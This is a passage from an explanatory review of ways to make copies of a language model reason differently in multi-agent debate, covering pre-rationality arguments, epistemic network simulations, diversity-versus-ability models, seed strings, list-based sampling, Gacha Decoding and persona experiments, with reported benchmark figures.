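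Hanson's main example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. To attribute their disagreement to different priors and remain pre-rational, each must believe that his own prior would have favored a smaller universe only in situations where a smaller one was more likely. Each must also believe that the other's prior is related to the truth only through its relation to his own. Ordinary theories of inheritance don't support such beliefs. If there were a gene for optimism, a woman wouldn't be more likely to inherit it when optimism was justified, and her genes would be no better a guide than her brother's.

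Hanson doesn't discuss AI, so applying the argument to copies is an inference, but it seems to fit them better than it fits siblings. People can dispute how genes and upbringing shaped their outlook, but if a copy's prompt records the coin toss, the origin of its prior is clear. The copy also has an obvious prior to return to, the probability the model gives without an assignment. If that is 60%, both copies should return to 60% before the debate starts, and they would no longer disagree.

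The inference requires the copy to know how it got its prior. An agent whose instructions simply describe it as skeptical of new drugs might suppose that the skepticism reflects some experience. It may then hold out longer, but only because the designer didn't tell it that its prior was chosen by a coin flip, which would have been a reason to give way.

*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls Hanson's argument "not clearly right", though worth careful consideration. One objection is that every prior comes from a process nobody has fully justified, so a person who gave up every belief with a doubtful origin would have nothing left to reason with. This is a serious problem for people, but a much weaker defense of a prior assigned by coin toss, because a copy can discard the coin's contribution and still have everything the model learned in training.

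A different way of assigning priors could give a copy some reason to trust its own. For example, a designer might test many priors on past questions and keep those that led to accurate answers. Private evidence is an even better reason to disagree, and Hanson's argument doesn't apply to it, because that argument concerns only differences that remain between people with the same information.

### Staying with a theory long enough to test it

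The best reply to Hanson, at least for copies, is that a group may search better if its members don't all give up on a hypothesis at once. The history of stomach ulcers is an example. In 1954 an American doctor examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but the stain used doesn't show the relevant species well. Most researchers then abandoned the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it decades later and won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

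The philosopher Kevin Zollman built models of this kind of failure, and *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes and retests them. In the simpler version, doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that works slightly more or slightly less often. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. Every round, each doctor prescribes the drug they favor to a batch of patients, sees their own and their colleagues' results, and updates by Bayes' rule. The old drug's success rate is already known, so prescribing it provides no information. If every doctor switches to it, nobody learns more about the new one.

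In Zollman's simulations, the new drug worked 50.1% of the time and each batch had 1,000 patients, so about 46% of batches would have fewer than 500 successes by chance. A doctor who is 52% confident in the new drug drops to 48% after seeing a batch with 480 successes, and stops prescribing it. If every doctor sees that batch, all those with similarly weak confidence may stop at once. If the doctors form a ring and see only their two neighbors' results, most keep testing the drug.

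Zollman found that the ring took longer to reach agreement but was more likely to settle on the better drug. He attributed this to transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts for a while and then ends. More extreme starting beliefs also preserved diversity, because they take more data to shift. When groups had both extreme beliefs and sparse links, disagreement lasted too long, and many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds.

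By Hanson's argument, these doctors' priors are unjustified. Their starting beliefs are random, so no doctor has grounds to think their own are better than a colleague's. Yet the group can benefit when the doctors are slow to abandon those beliefs.

Rosenstock and colleagues ran at least 10,000 simulations for each setting and found that sparse links help only in a limited range of conditions. With ten doctors and batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage was under 2% when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Larger batches and larger groups also reduced the advantage. With 100 doctors and a 50.1% success rate, the fully connected group found the better drug in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. The ring always found it, but took 1,977 rounds. Limiting communication helps mainly when there are few agents, little data and options that are almost equally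 good.

The benefit of transient diversity itself is more robust. Rosenstock and colleagues report that it holds in all the models they discuss. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently unrelated ways of improving teams, such as noisy communication and members' reluctance to change, work by producing transient diversity.

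Agents can also keep investigating both options without holding odd beliefs. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that stubborn or exploratory agents, who keep investigating both theories, are a better remedy than hiding good data. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, each agent tries the option it thinks is worse a fixed share of the time. When that share is large enough, fully connected groups do better than groups connected in a ring. Zollman's doctors need stubborn beliefs only because they never prescribe a drug they think is inferior. A program that runs copies of a model can assign half of them to each hypothesis.

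The models also assume that new data keeps arriving, since every round brings more patients. When copies debate an exam question from memory, no new data arrives. A copy that holds out in such a debate helps only if it uses the extra time to do something that could change the answer, such as running code or finishing a calculation.

### Different search rules

Random differences can help even when no agent has a belief to defend. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated agents looking for the highest value on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent's search rule is an ordered list of three step sizes. An agent with the rule (1, 4, 11) checks the point one step ahead, then four, then eleven, moving whenever it finds a higher value. It stops when none of its three steps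 leads to a higher value. The next agent continues from there, and the group stops when no agent can find a higher value.

Hong and Page compared the agents that did best alone with agents drawn at random. The random groups found higher values on average over 50 trials:

| Group size and longest step | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, up to 12 points ahead | 92.56 | 94.53 |
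| 20 agents, up to 12 points ahead | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 agents, up to 20 points ahead | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The agents had fairly similar abilities. In one run, the ten best averaged 87.1 working alone, and the ten chosen at random averaged 85.6. But the best agents used similar search rules, so they tended to get stuck at the same points. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that this happens when the landscape is rugged enough and there are many possible rules.

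Hong and Page also proved a theorem that people often summarize as "diversity trumps ability". It assumes that no agent ever makes a solution worse, that no single agent always finds the best one, that some agent can always improve on anything less than the best, and that one agent has the highest average performance. Under these conditions, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group outperforms a group of the same size made up of the best individuals from a larger random draw.

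In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The formal version requires only that some agent moves away from any point short of the best. The new point might have the same value as the old one, and Thompson gives a counterexample in which this leaves the whole group stuck. Requiring every point to have a different value fixes the proof.

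Thompson then uses a die to illustrate the repaired theorem. Each face stands for one of six agents, with unlimited copies of each. Fifty rolls almost certainly produce a group containing all six, which by assumption always finds the best solution. Rolling 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty agents almost certainly produces fifty copies of the single best agent. In this model, fifty copies perform exactly like one, which by assumption sometimes fails, so the first group unsurprisingly wins. Thompson objects that an employer can't clone job applicants, and that ten people painting a house wouldn't all paint the same wall.

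That assumption is more plausible for copies of a language model. Random sampling makes their answers vary somewhat, but fifty copies that approach a problem the same way may well get stuck on the same answer. The theorem gives a reason to vary where the copies look, but its proof doesn't show which variations are useful.

Thompson's rerun of the simulation also suggests that maximizing the differences between agents is a poor goal. Groups of ten agents with maximum diversity, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson concludes that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, not diversity. That distinction matters less for copies of one model, because a designer could vary them at random anyway.

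Other critics doubt how far the simulation generalizes. Singer, Bramson and colleagues found that its result depends on how random the landscape is. When values are completely random, a high value at one point gives no clue to the values around it, so there is little for an expert to know. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that the models don't provide reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) emphasizes that ability remains indispensable.

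The model also makes cooperation unusually easy, because every agent can see which of two points has the higher value. A bad search rule wastes some time but never leads the group to accept a worse solution. Debating agents usually can't compare answers this reliably, so a copy with a bad prior can mislead the others.

### One person guessing twice

The closest human equivalent to a group of copies may be one person answering the same question more than once. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked without warning for a second, different guess, from half the participants immediately and from the rest three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. When the second guess was immediate, averaging the two helped about a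 tenth as much as averaging with someone else's guess would have. After three weeks, it helped about a third as much.

In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tried to get a more useful second guess by changing the assumptions behind it. They asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events. Some students then had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too early or too late, and guess again from that perspective. Herzog and Hertwig call this dialectical bootstrapping. It works if the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the true date. For an event in 1800, guesses of 1780 and 1830 are off by 20 and 30 years, but their average is off by only 5.

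With these instructions, the average of the two guesses was 4.1% more accurate than the first guess, and 72% of the students benefited, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. Students who made two best estimates gained 0.3%. Some of that difference may arise because people without special instructions often repeat their first answer, so averaging changes nothing. When researchers used accuracy measures unaffected by the number of repeated answers, the difference between the two groups disappeared.

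*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) found that averaging many guesses from the same person was hardly ever better than averaging two guesses from different people. If different people's errors were independent, the formula for the effective number of agents would put the correlation between one person's errors at about 0.5 or higher.

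These experiments used numerical estimates, and copies voting on a multiple-choice question can't average two wrong answers into a better one. But the experiments do show that a second perspective can be useful to someone who has no reason to prefer it to the first. Herzog and Hertwig's students didn't have to defend their second guess, because both guesses went into the average.

### Searching with one prior and judging with another

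A copy can use a randomly assigned prior to decide what to investigate without counting it as evidence for the answer. In the earlier example, one copy has 80% confidence that a drug works and the other has 30%. Without an assigned prior, the model's confidence might be 60%. The optimistic copy looks for signs that the drug works and finds a trial result that is three times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. Both copies read the result and accept that ratio.

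If the two copies update their assigned priors, they end at 92% and 56%. They now agree about the evidence, so the remaining gap comes entirely from the coin flip that assigned the priors. If they update the model's original 60% instead, both arrive at 82%. The assignment may have helped them find the result, but it should not affect the final judgment. A designer could give the collected findings to a fresh copy that never received an assigned prior.

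That copy would also need to know how the others searched. Suppose an optimistic copy would find a persuasive argument 90% of the time if the drug worked, and 60% of the time if it didn't. Hearing that it has found one should then raise a 60% belief that the drug works to only 69%. A computer-checked proof needs no such adjustment, because its validity doesn't depend on who looked for it or why.

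## Random seeds: sampling noise, seed strings and random choice among ideas

A program can give copies different starting points at random, so that no designer has to write them. Chance can affect which words a copy writes, which answers open the debate, which meaningless string appears in the prompt, or which idea is picked from a list the model has written. Random choice among ideas produces the most varied responses, but researchers have tried it only on open-ended work such as chat and stories. Debate experiments have so far tested only higher temperatures and varied opening answers.

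### Randomness in the choice of words

Temperature acts on one word at a time. Suppose a copy writing about the minimum wage has to fill the gap in "The increase will ... employment". At temperature 1, it gives "reduce" a 60% chance, "lower" 35% and "raise" 5%. At temperature 2, these become 49%, 37% and 14%. But "reduce" and "lower" mean the same thing, so 86% of copies still make the same claim, down from 95%.

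Most word choices in an answer are like the choice between "reduce" and "lower", which doesn't change the argument. By the time a copy reaches a word that matters to the argument, its earlier reasoning has often made one choice far more likely than the rest. If "raise" had only a 0.1% chance, a temperature of 2 would increase that to about 2%.

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write 100 stories at each of seven temperatures, from almost 0 to 2. Measured by embeddings, stories written at high temperatures were hardly further from the model's most likely story than those written at low ones. In a separate test, 36 readers rated 31 stories on five-point scales. Each increase of 1 in temperature raised novelty by about 0.3 points and made the stories about 0.24 points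 harder to follow. Higher temperatures produce unusual stories sooner, but Peeperkorn and colleagues found no sign that raising the temperature reaches a larger part of what the model can write.

Geng and colleagues used much higher temperatures with gpt-oss-120b, but restricted each draw to the ten most likely tokens. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is calculated the same way as K\*, the effective number of distinct outputs, and counted only responses that passed a quality check. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 increased the score from 2.4 to 3.3 for chat but lowered it from 5.3 to 3.1 for stories. When each draw could include the twenty most likely tokens, the score for stories fell to 0.4 because few passed the quality check.

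The results in debate are no better. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that five copies of Qwen2.5-7B gave an average of 1.18 distinct answers at temperature 0.8, 1.45 at 1.0 and 1.42 at 1.2. Accuracy was also highest at 1.0. At 1.2, the copies often reached the same answer in different words, or wrote it in Chinese or Korean. Giving each agent its own temperature hasn't helped either.

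### Drawing extra answers and keeping the varied ones

Zhu and colleagues had more success by choosing which answers open the debate. Their program draws ten answers from the model and keeps five, adding at each step the answer that most increases the number of distinct ones. The five then start an ordinary debate that lasts five rounds. They tested this on two small models:

| Test | Qwen: vote | Qwen: debate | Qwen: varied start | Llama: vote | Llama: debate | Llama: varied start |
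|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 90.8% | 84.7% | 92.0% | 87.0% | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 80.8% | 72.7% | 83.6% | 71.8% | 68.8% | 72.1% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 76.2% | 69.8% | 77.9% | 68.6% | 66.7% | 70.1% |
| Formal logic (part of MMLU) | 54.8% | 57.1% | 58.7% | 53.2% | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Medicine (part of MMLU) | 80.6% | 73.4% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 77.2% | 80.5% |
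| All of MMLU | 76.4% | 72.7% | 74.3% | 71.1% | 68.0% | 68.7% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 33.5% | 33.9% | 33.4% | 29.0% | 31.6% | 32.1% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 88.0% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 83.2% | 80.2% | 87.7% |

The varied start beat ordinary debate in 15 of the 16 comparisons. It beat voting in 11 and scored about one percentage point higher on average. Voting won by more than two points with both models on the full MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and won narrowly with Qwen on graduate science and with Llama on school maths and medicine.

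A one-point lead is small when the varied start uses 30 answers per question and the vote uses five. The 30 consist of ten initial answers to choose from and five more in each of four further rounds. Zhu and colleagues don't report a vote among 30 answers. Such a vote might improve little on a vote among five, since the copies' errors are correlated, but a gain of one point would be enough to match the varied start.

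The selection does bring more right answers into the debate. With ordinary sampling, at least one of the five opening answers was right in 79% of Qwen's debates and 74% of Llama's. With a varied start, those shares rose to 91% and 90%. The average number of distinct answers rose from 1.45 to 1.61 for Qwen and from 1.92 to 2.32 for Llama.

Qwen's two figures are hard to reconcile. Per 100 questions, the selection added 16 distinct answers, and 12 more questions had a right answer among the five. So about three in four of the added answers must have been right, which is surprising for answers too rare to appear in five ordinary draws. The two measurements may cover different questions. The agents often failed to settle on the extra right answers during debate. On the full MMLU, the varied start improved on ordinary debate by only 1.6 points with Qwen and 0.7 with Llama.

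Zhu and colleagues prove that a varied start makes a debate more likely to succeed, assuming that the chance of success never falls as the number of distinct opening answers rises. In their data, copies give more distinct answers on harder tests, so across questions, more variety tends to go with lower accuracy. But the assumption is about adding distinct answers to a debate on the same question. The nearest measurement is the correlation between the number of distinct opening answers and the gain from debate over 26,624 cases. It was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, so variety accounted for at most half a percent of the variation in the gain.

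To illustrate the theorem, they suppose that each of s distinct ideas has an independent chance p of being right, and that the debate succeeds whenever at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ˢ

If each idea has a 30% chance of being right (p = 30%), the chance of success rises from 30% with one idea to 51% with two. But the formula assumes that these chances are independent, and they aren't on a multiple-choice question, where only one answer can be right. It also assumes that the agents always recognise a right answer, which they often fail to do in debate.

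Adding a distinct answer can hurt because the program has to drop a duplicate to make room, and duplicates are informative. Suppose seven of ten answers are A, which is right, two are B and one is C. The program selects five, starting with one of each. If it picks the other two at random from the remaining six As and one B, an average of 2.7 of the five are right, so the share of right answers falls from 70% to 54%. Agents that only count answers would then become less confident in A.

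The selection helps when most copies are wrong. If eight answers are B, one is C and one is A, the correct answer, a random five would include A half the time, while the selection always includes it. Whether the method helps overall depends on how often agents can tell that the lone A has the better argument. A program could at least tell the agents how many of the original answers were A, B and C when it gives them the five. Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to train agents to report and use confidence.

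### Meaningless strings in the prompt

Temperature adds randomness after the model has computed its probabilities. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, instead added randomness at the start of the text. They trained models on examples that each began with an arbitrary string of characters, a method they call seed-conditioning. After training, new strings produced varied outputs even when the program always took the most likely token.

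One of their examples suggests why this might help: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever invents this joke has to think of "sneakers" first, although it comes last. A model that samples word by word has to commit to "shoes" and "spies" before it has settled on a punchline. A string at the start could settle the punchline before the first word. Similarly, a debater needs an outlook before its first sentence.

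Nagarajan and colleagues offer this only as speculation, and say they don't yet understand why strings unrelated to the examples work. They tested the method on four artificial tasks, such as naming two nodes of a memorised network and the node that links them. The score counted outputs that were valid, unrepeated and absent from the training data. A two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained without strings scored close to zero even with temperature sampling, and longer strings gave higher scores. The method requires special training, and nobody knows whether it works with realistic data.

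With an ordinary model, the prompt has to explain what the string is for. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string and then use it to make a choice. The model often adds up the characters' numerical codes, divides by the number of options and takes the remainder. For example, the codes of "k7Q" are 107, 55 and 81, which total 243. With three options, the remainder is zero, so the model picks option zero.

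The seed string corrects a strong bias. Misaki and Akiba prompted models to flip a coin with a 30% chance of heads. Without the string, GPT-4o's distance from the target distribution was 0.117, exactly the value for a model that outputs tails every time. With the string, the distance fell to 0.010. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, it fell from 0.070 to 0.0015, about as close as a real random number generator gets.

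The evidence on open-ended requests conflicts. Misaki and Akiba drew eight responses per request from DeepSeek-R1 and found 6.2 distinct ones with the string, 4.7 without it and 5.6 at a higher temperature. Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, found that the string reduced variety in other models. The number of distinct responses out of 20 fell from 15.3 to 4.7 for GPT-5-mini and from 11.0 to 6.0 for Qwen3-4B. Misaki and Akiba warn that models below about eight billion parameters may fail to carry out the instructions, which could explain the Qwen result but probably not the GPT-5-mini one. Geng and colleagues supplied the strings from outside and found small gains in chat. The Vendi score rose from 1.8 to 2.9 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1.9 to 2.1 with GPT-5.5.

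Zhang, Xin and Zhong also measured how much of the randomness reaches the response. If s is the random ingredient, w the response and X the request, their transmission score is

I(w; s | X) / H(s | X)

The score is the information the response contains about the ingredient, divided by the ingredient's entropy. If a program picks one of eight outlines at random, the choice has 3 bits of entropy. If a reader can always tell from the response which outline the model used, the score is 1. If the reader can only narrow it down to four, the response contains 1 bit and the score is a third.

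For Qwen3-4B on chat requests, random strings scored 0.003 and outlines about 0.5. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because a long random string contains far more information than a choice between a few responses could use. But the strings also had almost no effect on the responses in absolute terms.

In debates about questions with one right answer, a seed string is a poor way to choose the answer, because a copy that uses its string to pick one of four multiple-choice options is guessing. Misaki and Akiba say the method isn't effective on such questions and might distract the model. A copy could still use its string to choose where to start looking, if it has a list of places to look.

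### Asking for a list of ideas

The simplest way to get such a list is to ask the model for several responses at once, each with an estimated probability, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) do in *Verbalized Sampling*. They can prompt for a sample from the whole range of responses, or only for ones with a probability below 10%.

They also measured the raters' preference for typical text, which helps to narrow models in post-training. In 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct, those that a base model found more likely got higher ratings for helpfulness. The reward therefore includes a term α · log π_base(y|x), with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. Putting this into the standard formula for preference training gives, for equally good answers,

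π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/λ

Here λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to the base model, so it equals 1/β in the earlier formula. With α = 0.57 and λ = 0.1, γ is 6.7. If the base model gave two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time, they would then appear 94% and 6% of the time.

The most typical reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one familiar joke, but the most typical reply to a request for five jokes is a list of different ones. In creative writing, Zhang, Yu and colleagues got 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety from requests for lists as from direct requests, and the increase was greater for larger models. They also tested simulated dialogues, questions with many valid answers and writing training data, but not debate.

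Asking for probabilities may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling on simple questions with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 50 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 90% of the possibilities, and asking for probabilities in the same prompt reduced that to 84%. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the two prompts did about equally well. In Geng and colleagues' tests, plain lists beat verbalized sampling on chat with every model in the main comparison, but verbalized sampling did better on stories.

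Zhang, Xin and Zhong separate listing ideas from writing responses. In one version, the model first writes a set of outlines, each with four to six keywords for things like tone, perspective and focus, and then writes one response from each outline. In the other, the model lists several dimensions and possible values for each, and a program combines the values into outlines that differ on as many dimensions as possible. When they forced the outlines to share more values, the responses became proportionally more alike, which is good evidence that the outlines caused the variety.

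One of their five test sets comes close to debate, with the model writing arguments on 41 debate topics. Both outline methods produced more varied arguments on it than direct requests, verbalized sampling or random strings did. But no agent read or answered another's argument, and they didn't test whether the added variety would help a group reach a better conclusion.

### Planning with dice

A single list can hold only so many good ideas before they start to repeat. Geng and colleagues' method, Gacha Decoding, gets around this by splitting one large choice into several small ones and rolling dice for each. The name comes from vending machines that dispense random toys. For a chat request, the steps are:

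1. The model names up to four decisions that would shape a response, phrased as questions, without answering them.
2. For the first decision, it lists at least 24 options. An outside random number generator picks one, with equal chances for all.
3. The model lists options for the next decision that fit what the generator has already picked, and the generator picks again. This repeats until every decision has a value.
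4. The model lists eight overall approaches consistent with those choices, and the generator picks one.
5. A fresh copy receives the request and all the choices and writes the response. If a choice conflicts with the request, it drops the choice.

Eight approaches and four decisions with 24 options each give about 2.7 million possible paths, though many would lead to similar responses. Later lists also depend on earlier picks. Once the generator has set a story in ancient Rome, the model can suggest gladiators or a conspiracy in the Senate, which it might not have thought of when listing whole plots.

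With 256 responses per chat request from Claude Opus 4.8, the Vendi scores were:

| Method | Variety among responses that passed the quality check | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.8 | 95% |
| Random string | 2.9 | 98% |
| Verbalized sampling | 4.1 | 95% |
| Random persona | 5.5 | 94% |
| Plain list | 7.9 | 89% |
| Gacha Decoding | 13.1 | 80% |

One chat response in five failed the check, so a designer using the method to start a debate would want to filter the results. For stories, the pass rate was 98%, higher than for direct requests. When asked for a horror story set in a Singapore apartment building, Gacha Decoding produced several stories in the second person, while the other methods produced none in 256 attempts.

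Gacha Decoding needed only about 55 responses to match the variety of 256 from plain lists, but it used many more calls to the model. Each of its responses takes seven calls, or about 385 in all. A plain list gives 32 responses per call, so 256 responses take only eight calls. The calls differ in length, so these totals only roughly compare the computation used. For a debate among five agents, the extra computation hardly matters, since preparing their starting points takes 30 calls.

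Geng and colleagues tested the method with parts of it removed. With 128 chat responses from Opus 4.8, the full method scored 10.6. When the model chose from its own lists instead of leaving the choice to an outside generator, the score dropped to 5.3, because the model kept choosing options near the middle. Asking for each decision directly, without a list, gave 5.7, so the generator contributed about as much as the lists did. Listing complete plans gave 7.6, and making the decisions independently of one another gave 8.0.

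The method also works without random sampling. When gpt-oss-120b always wrote the most likely token, variety in chat fell by only 5%, compared with 38% for plain lists. Among the Qwen 3.5 models, those that followed instructions better produced more variety with Gacha Decoding, but their direct answers to chat requests were more alike. If that holds for future models, the method could help make strong copies differ.

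Still, the tests covered chat, stories, image captions and protein design, but not debate. The Vendi score has the same weakness as K\*, which rose when personas changed the copies' writing style but did little to improve their accuracy.

### Three starting outlooks on one question

Adapting the method to debate is straightforward. Take the question of whether a city should limit rent increases. The designer asks for decisions that lead to different ways of investigating the question, without deciding the answer. The model might suggest three decisions: whose situation to examine first, what evidence to look at, and over what period. For each one it lists six options, and a die picks one. Three copies could then start from these outlooks:

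| Decision | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose situation first? | Rolled 2: current tenants | Rolled 5: people moving to the city | Rolled 6: small landlords |
| What evidence? | Rolled 4: how often tenants move or face eviction | Rolled 1: how many flats come up for rent | Rolled 3: spending on repairs |
| Over what period? | Rolled 3: two years | Rolled 6: fifteen years | Rolled 2: five years |

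The second list depends on the first roll. A copy that starts with small landlords would naturally list repairs, but one that starts with newcomers might not. The first copy may conclude that a limit keeps people in their homes, and the second that it leaves fewer flats for anyone else. Both can be right, so the copies can share these findings as well as their verdicts.

The designer did not hard-code any of these outlooks or choose details such as landlords or a fifteen-year period. They wrote one general instruction, which would work equally well for a question about school hours or fishing quotas. The wording of the instruction still has some influence. For stories, Geng and colleagues told the model which eight features to vary, and later measured variety using the same eight.

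The random number generator chooses only where a copy looks. This matters because if it also chose whether the copy supports or opposes the limit, both sides would be equally likely, however strong the evidence for one of them was. The generator is also as likely to pick a weak option from a list of 24 as the best one. That does little harm as long as the group doesn't treat the pick as evidence, just as it shouldn't treat the coin toss that assigned a prior as evidence.

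A useful test would apply the transmission score to the copies' verdicts instead of their prose. If all three copies wrote very different essays but opposed the limit, an embedding of the essays would show plenty of variety even though the verdicts were the same. A fair baseline would be a single copy that works through the same three outlooks in turn and then answers. If it did just as well, the benefit would come from the random choice of outlooks, and the debate would have added nothing.

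The options are also limited to what the model can think of. Every list comes from the same weights, so rolling dice can't add knowledge the model lacks. Suppose landlords in this city have been turning flats into holiday lets, and the model doesn't know. It might list holiday lets as a possibility, but a copy couldn't learn from any roll how many flats the city has lost.

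## Written personas and instructed disagreement

The most direct way to make copies differ is to tell each one who to be or which side to take. This takes only a sentence or two per agent, but unlike with random starting points, the designer has to write every view in advance. In a large test from 2026, personas made small models less accurate, and more varied personas didn't make the copies' first answers differ more. Instructions to disagree changed what agents wrote much more than what they concluded.

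### Early role prompts and opposed debaters

Researchers were using both methods by 2023. In *ChatEval* (2023), several agents, each with its own role prompt, discuss the quality of a text before judging it. To test whether the roles mattered, the researchers replaced these prompts with a single one that called every agent an annotator. Two ChatGPT agents with this shared role did worse than two with different roles, and no better in practice than a single agent.

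*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) instead had agents argue "tit for tat", while a judge managed the debate and settled on a final answer. The aim was to prevent "degeneration of thought", in which a model that is confident of an answer produces no new ideas when asked to reflect, even if the answer is wrong. An opponent can raise objections that the model doesn't raise against itself. But the method worked well only when the opposition was modest and the debate could end early, so stronger instructions to disagree didn't always improve the answers.

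### Personas from near-identical to very different

For *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng ran more than 5,500 debates and votes with 23 open models from eleven developers. The tasks were arithmetic, school maths (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and writing biographies of computer scientists. Each run covered 100 questions or 40 biographies. Every debate had a matching vote with the same number of answers.

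The personas came from a list of 50 deliberately odd characters, including a Zen master who speaks only in riddles, a pirate captain, an infant who can't talk yet, and a systems engineer who thinks about how parts depend on one another. Three copies of a model each received one persona and debated for three rounds. The baseline was three copies that debated without personas.

A list of 50 characters gives 19,600 possible teams of three. To rank them by variety, Ferreira and colleagues had each model convert the personas into embeddings, then computed the determinant of the team's similarity matrix. If every pair in a team has similarity s, the determinant is

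(1 − s)² · (1 + 2s)

Three unrelated personas score 1, three with similarities of 0.5 score 0.5, and three with similarities of 0.9 score only 0.028. For each model, the researchers picked eleven teams that ran from the lowest score to the highest. The teams at the two ends compare with plain debate as follows, in percentage points:

| Task | Three near-identical personas | Three most varied personas |
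|---|---|---|
| School maths | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| Exam questions | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| Common sense | −7.3 | −4.4 |
| Biographies (share of checkable claims that were right) | −7.1 | −3.8 |

Arithmetic scores barely changed, because most of the models already got nearly everything right. Across the four tasks with definite answers, a single agent averaged 80.4%, the most varied persona teams 81.9%, plain debate 84.4% and a vote among nine answers 84.8%. The persona teams also generated nine answers per question, but scored only 1.5 points higher than a single agent answering once.

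Ferreira and colleagues call the loss a persona tax. They suggest that playing a character uses up capacity that a small model needs for the task, largely regardless of which character it is. But the effects of individual personas differed by as much as 21 points, and the length of the description explained less than 9% of the variation, which suggests that the choice of character matters a great deal. Playing some of these characters would lower anyone's exam score, and one character's only role is to argue the opposite of the majority opinion.

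Ministral-3-8B fell from 72% to 39% on the common sense task when its copies played the most varied personas. That drop accounts for about a third of the average loss across models on that task, but most of the other models also lost a few points.

They explain the partial recovery by saying that near-identical personas push all three copies towards the same mistakes, while varied ones cause different mistakes that a vote can remove. If so, more varied teams should usually disagree more in the first round. But on these exam questions, teams of very different characters didn't disagree any more than teams of near-identical ones. Within each model and task, the correlation between persona variety and first-round disagreement averaged −0.01.

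Varying the temperature made no measurable difference either. Over 92 combinations of model and task, votes that used temperatures from 0.5 to 1 were 0.1 to 0.4 points less accurate than votes that used only temperature 1, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The persona teams ran at temperature 1 while the plain teams used a range, but that effect is too small to explain the persona teams' losses of four to seven points on the exam-style tasks. On biographies the range added about two points, so it may explain part of the loss there.

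### Mixed teams and stronger models

Ferreira and colleagues also built 80 teams of three different models. These teams corrected a wrong first-round majority 64% of the time, against 43% for teams of copies, so the members seem to have learned something from one another. But a vote among nine answers from the same models, three from each, scored 89.4%, while debate scored 88.4%. Debate beat voting in only 83 of 320 comparisons. For teams made up entirely of strong models, however, debate scored 0.4 points higher than voting.

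These are all fairly small models. The persona penalty shrank as models became more capable, with a correlation of 0.46, so it may disappear in the strongest ones. Results from the largest model in the study, Llama-4-Scout, support this slightly. With varied personas, it scored higher than its own nine-answer vote on exam questions (87% to 83%) and common sense (91% to 89%), but lower on school maths (94% to 96%) and biographies (59% to 69%). The first three comparisons cover only 100 questions each, so those gaps are only two to four questions.

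### Where personas helped

Yang and colleagues reported much better results. In their main comparison, personas raised average accuracy by 4 to 9 points in votes and by 3 to 7 points in debates, depending on the number of agents. However, those agents ran on three different models.

For copies, the gain was only about half a point, so the two studies' results are closer than they look. Ferreira and colleagues found losses of one to four points with their most varied personas, and the choice of personas could easily explain the difference. Yang and colleagues used roles that suited the tasks, such as an expert mathematician and a careful logician. Votes among four or more Qwen copies gained 6 to 12 points on formal logic, where personas had also helped Llama's votes a lot. Telling a model to be a careful logician plausibly helps on a logic test in a way that an unrelated role, such as a pirate,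 doesn't. Choi and colleagues' professions, such as doctor, also gave a small gain on medical questions.

It is unclear why the same personas would help mixed teams about ten times as much as teams of copies. If a persona improves an agent's reasoning, it should do so whoever the other agents are. If it works by making errors less correlated, copies should benefit most, because their errors are the most alike to begin with. A useful test would give the same copies both ordinary professional personas and odd ones. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng wrote 50 ordinary personas, including a meticulous analyst, but used them only for early calibration.

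### Telling agents to be hostile

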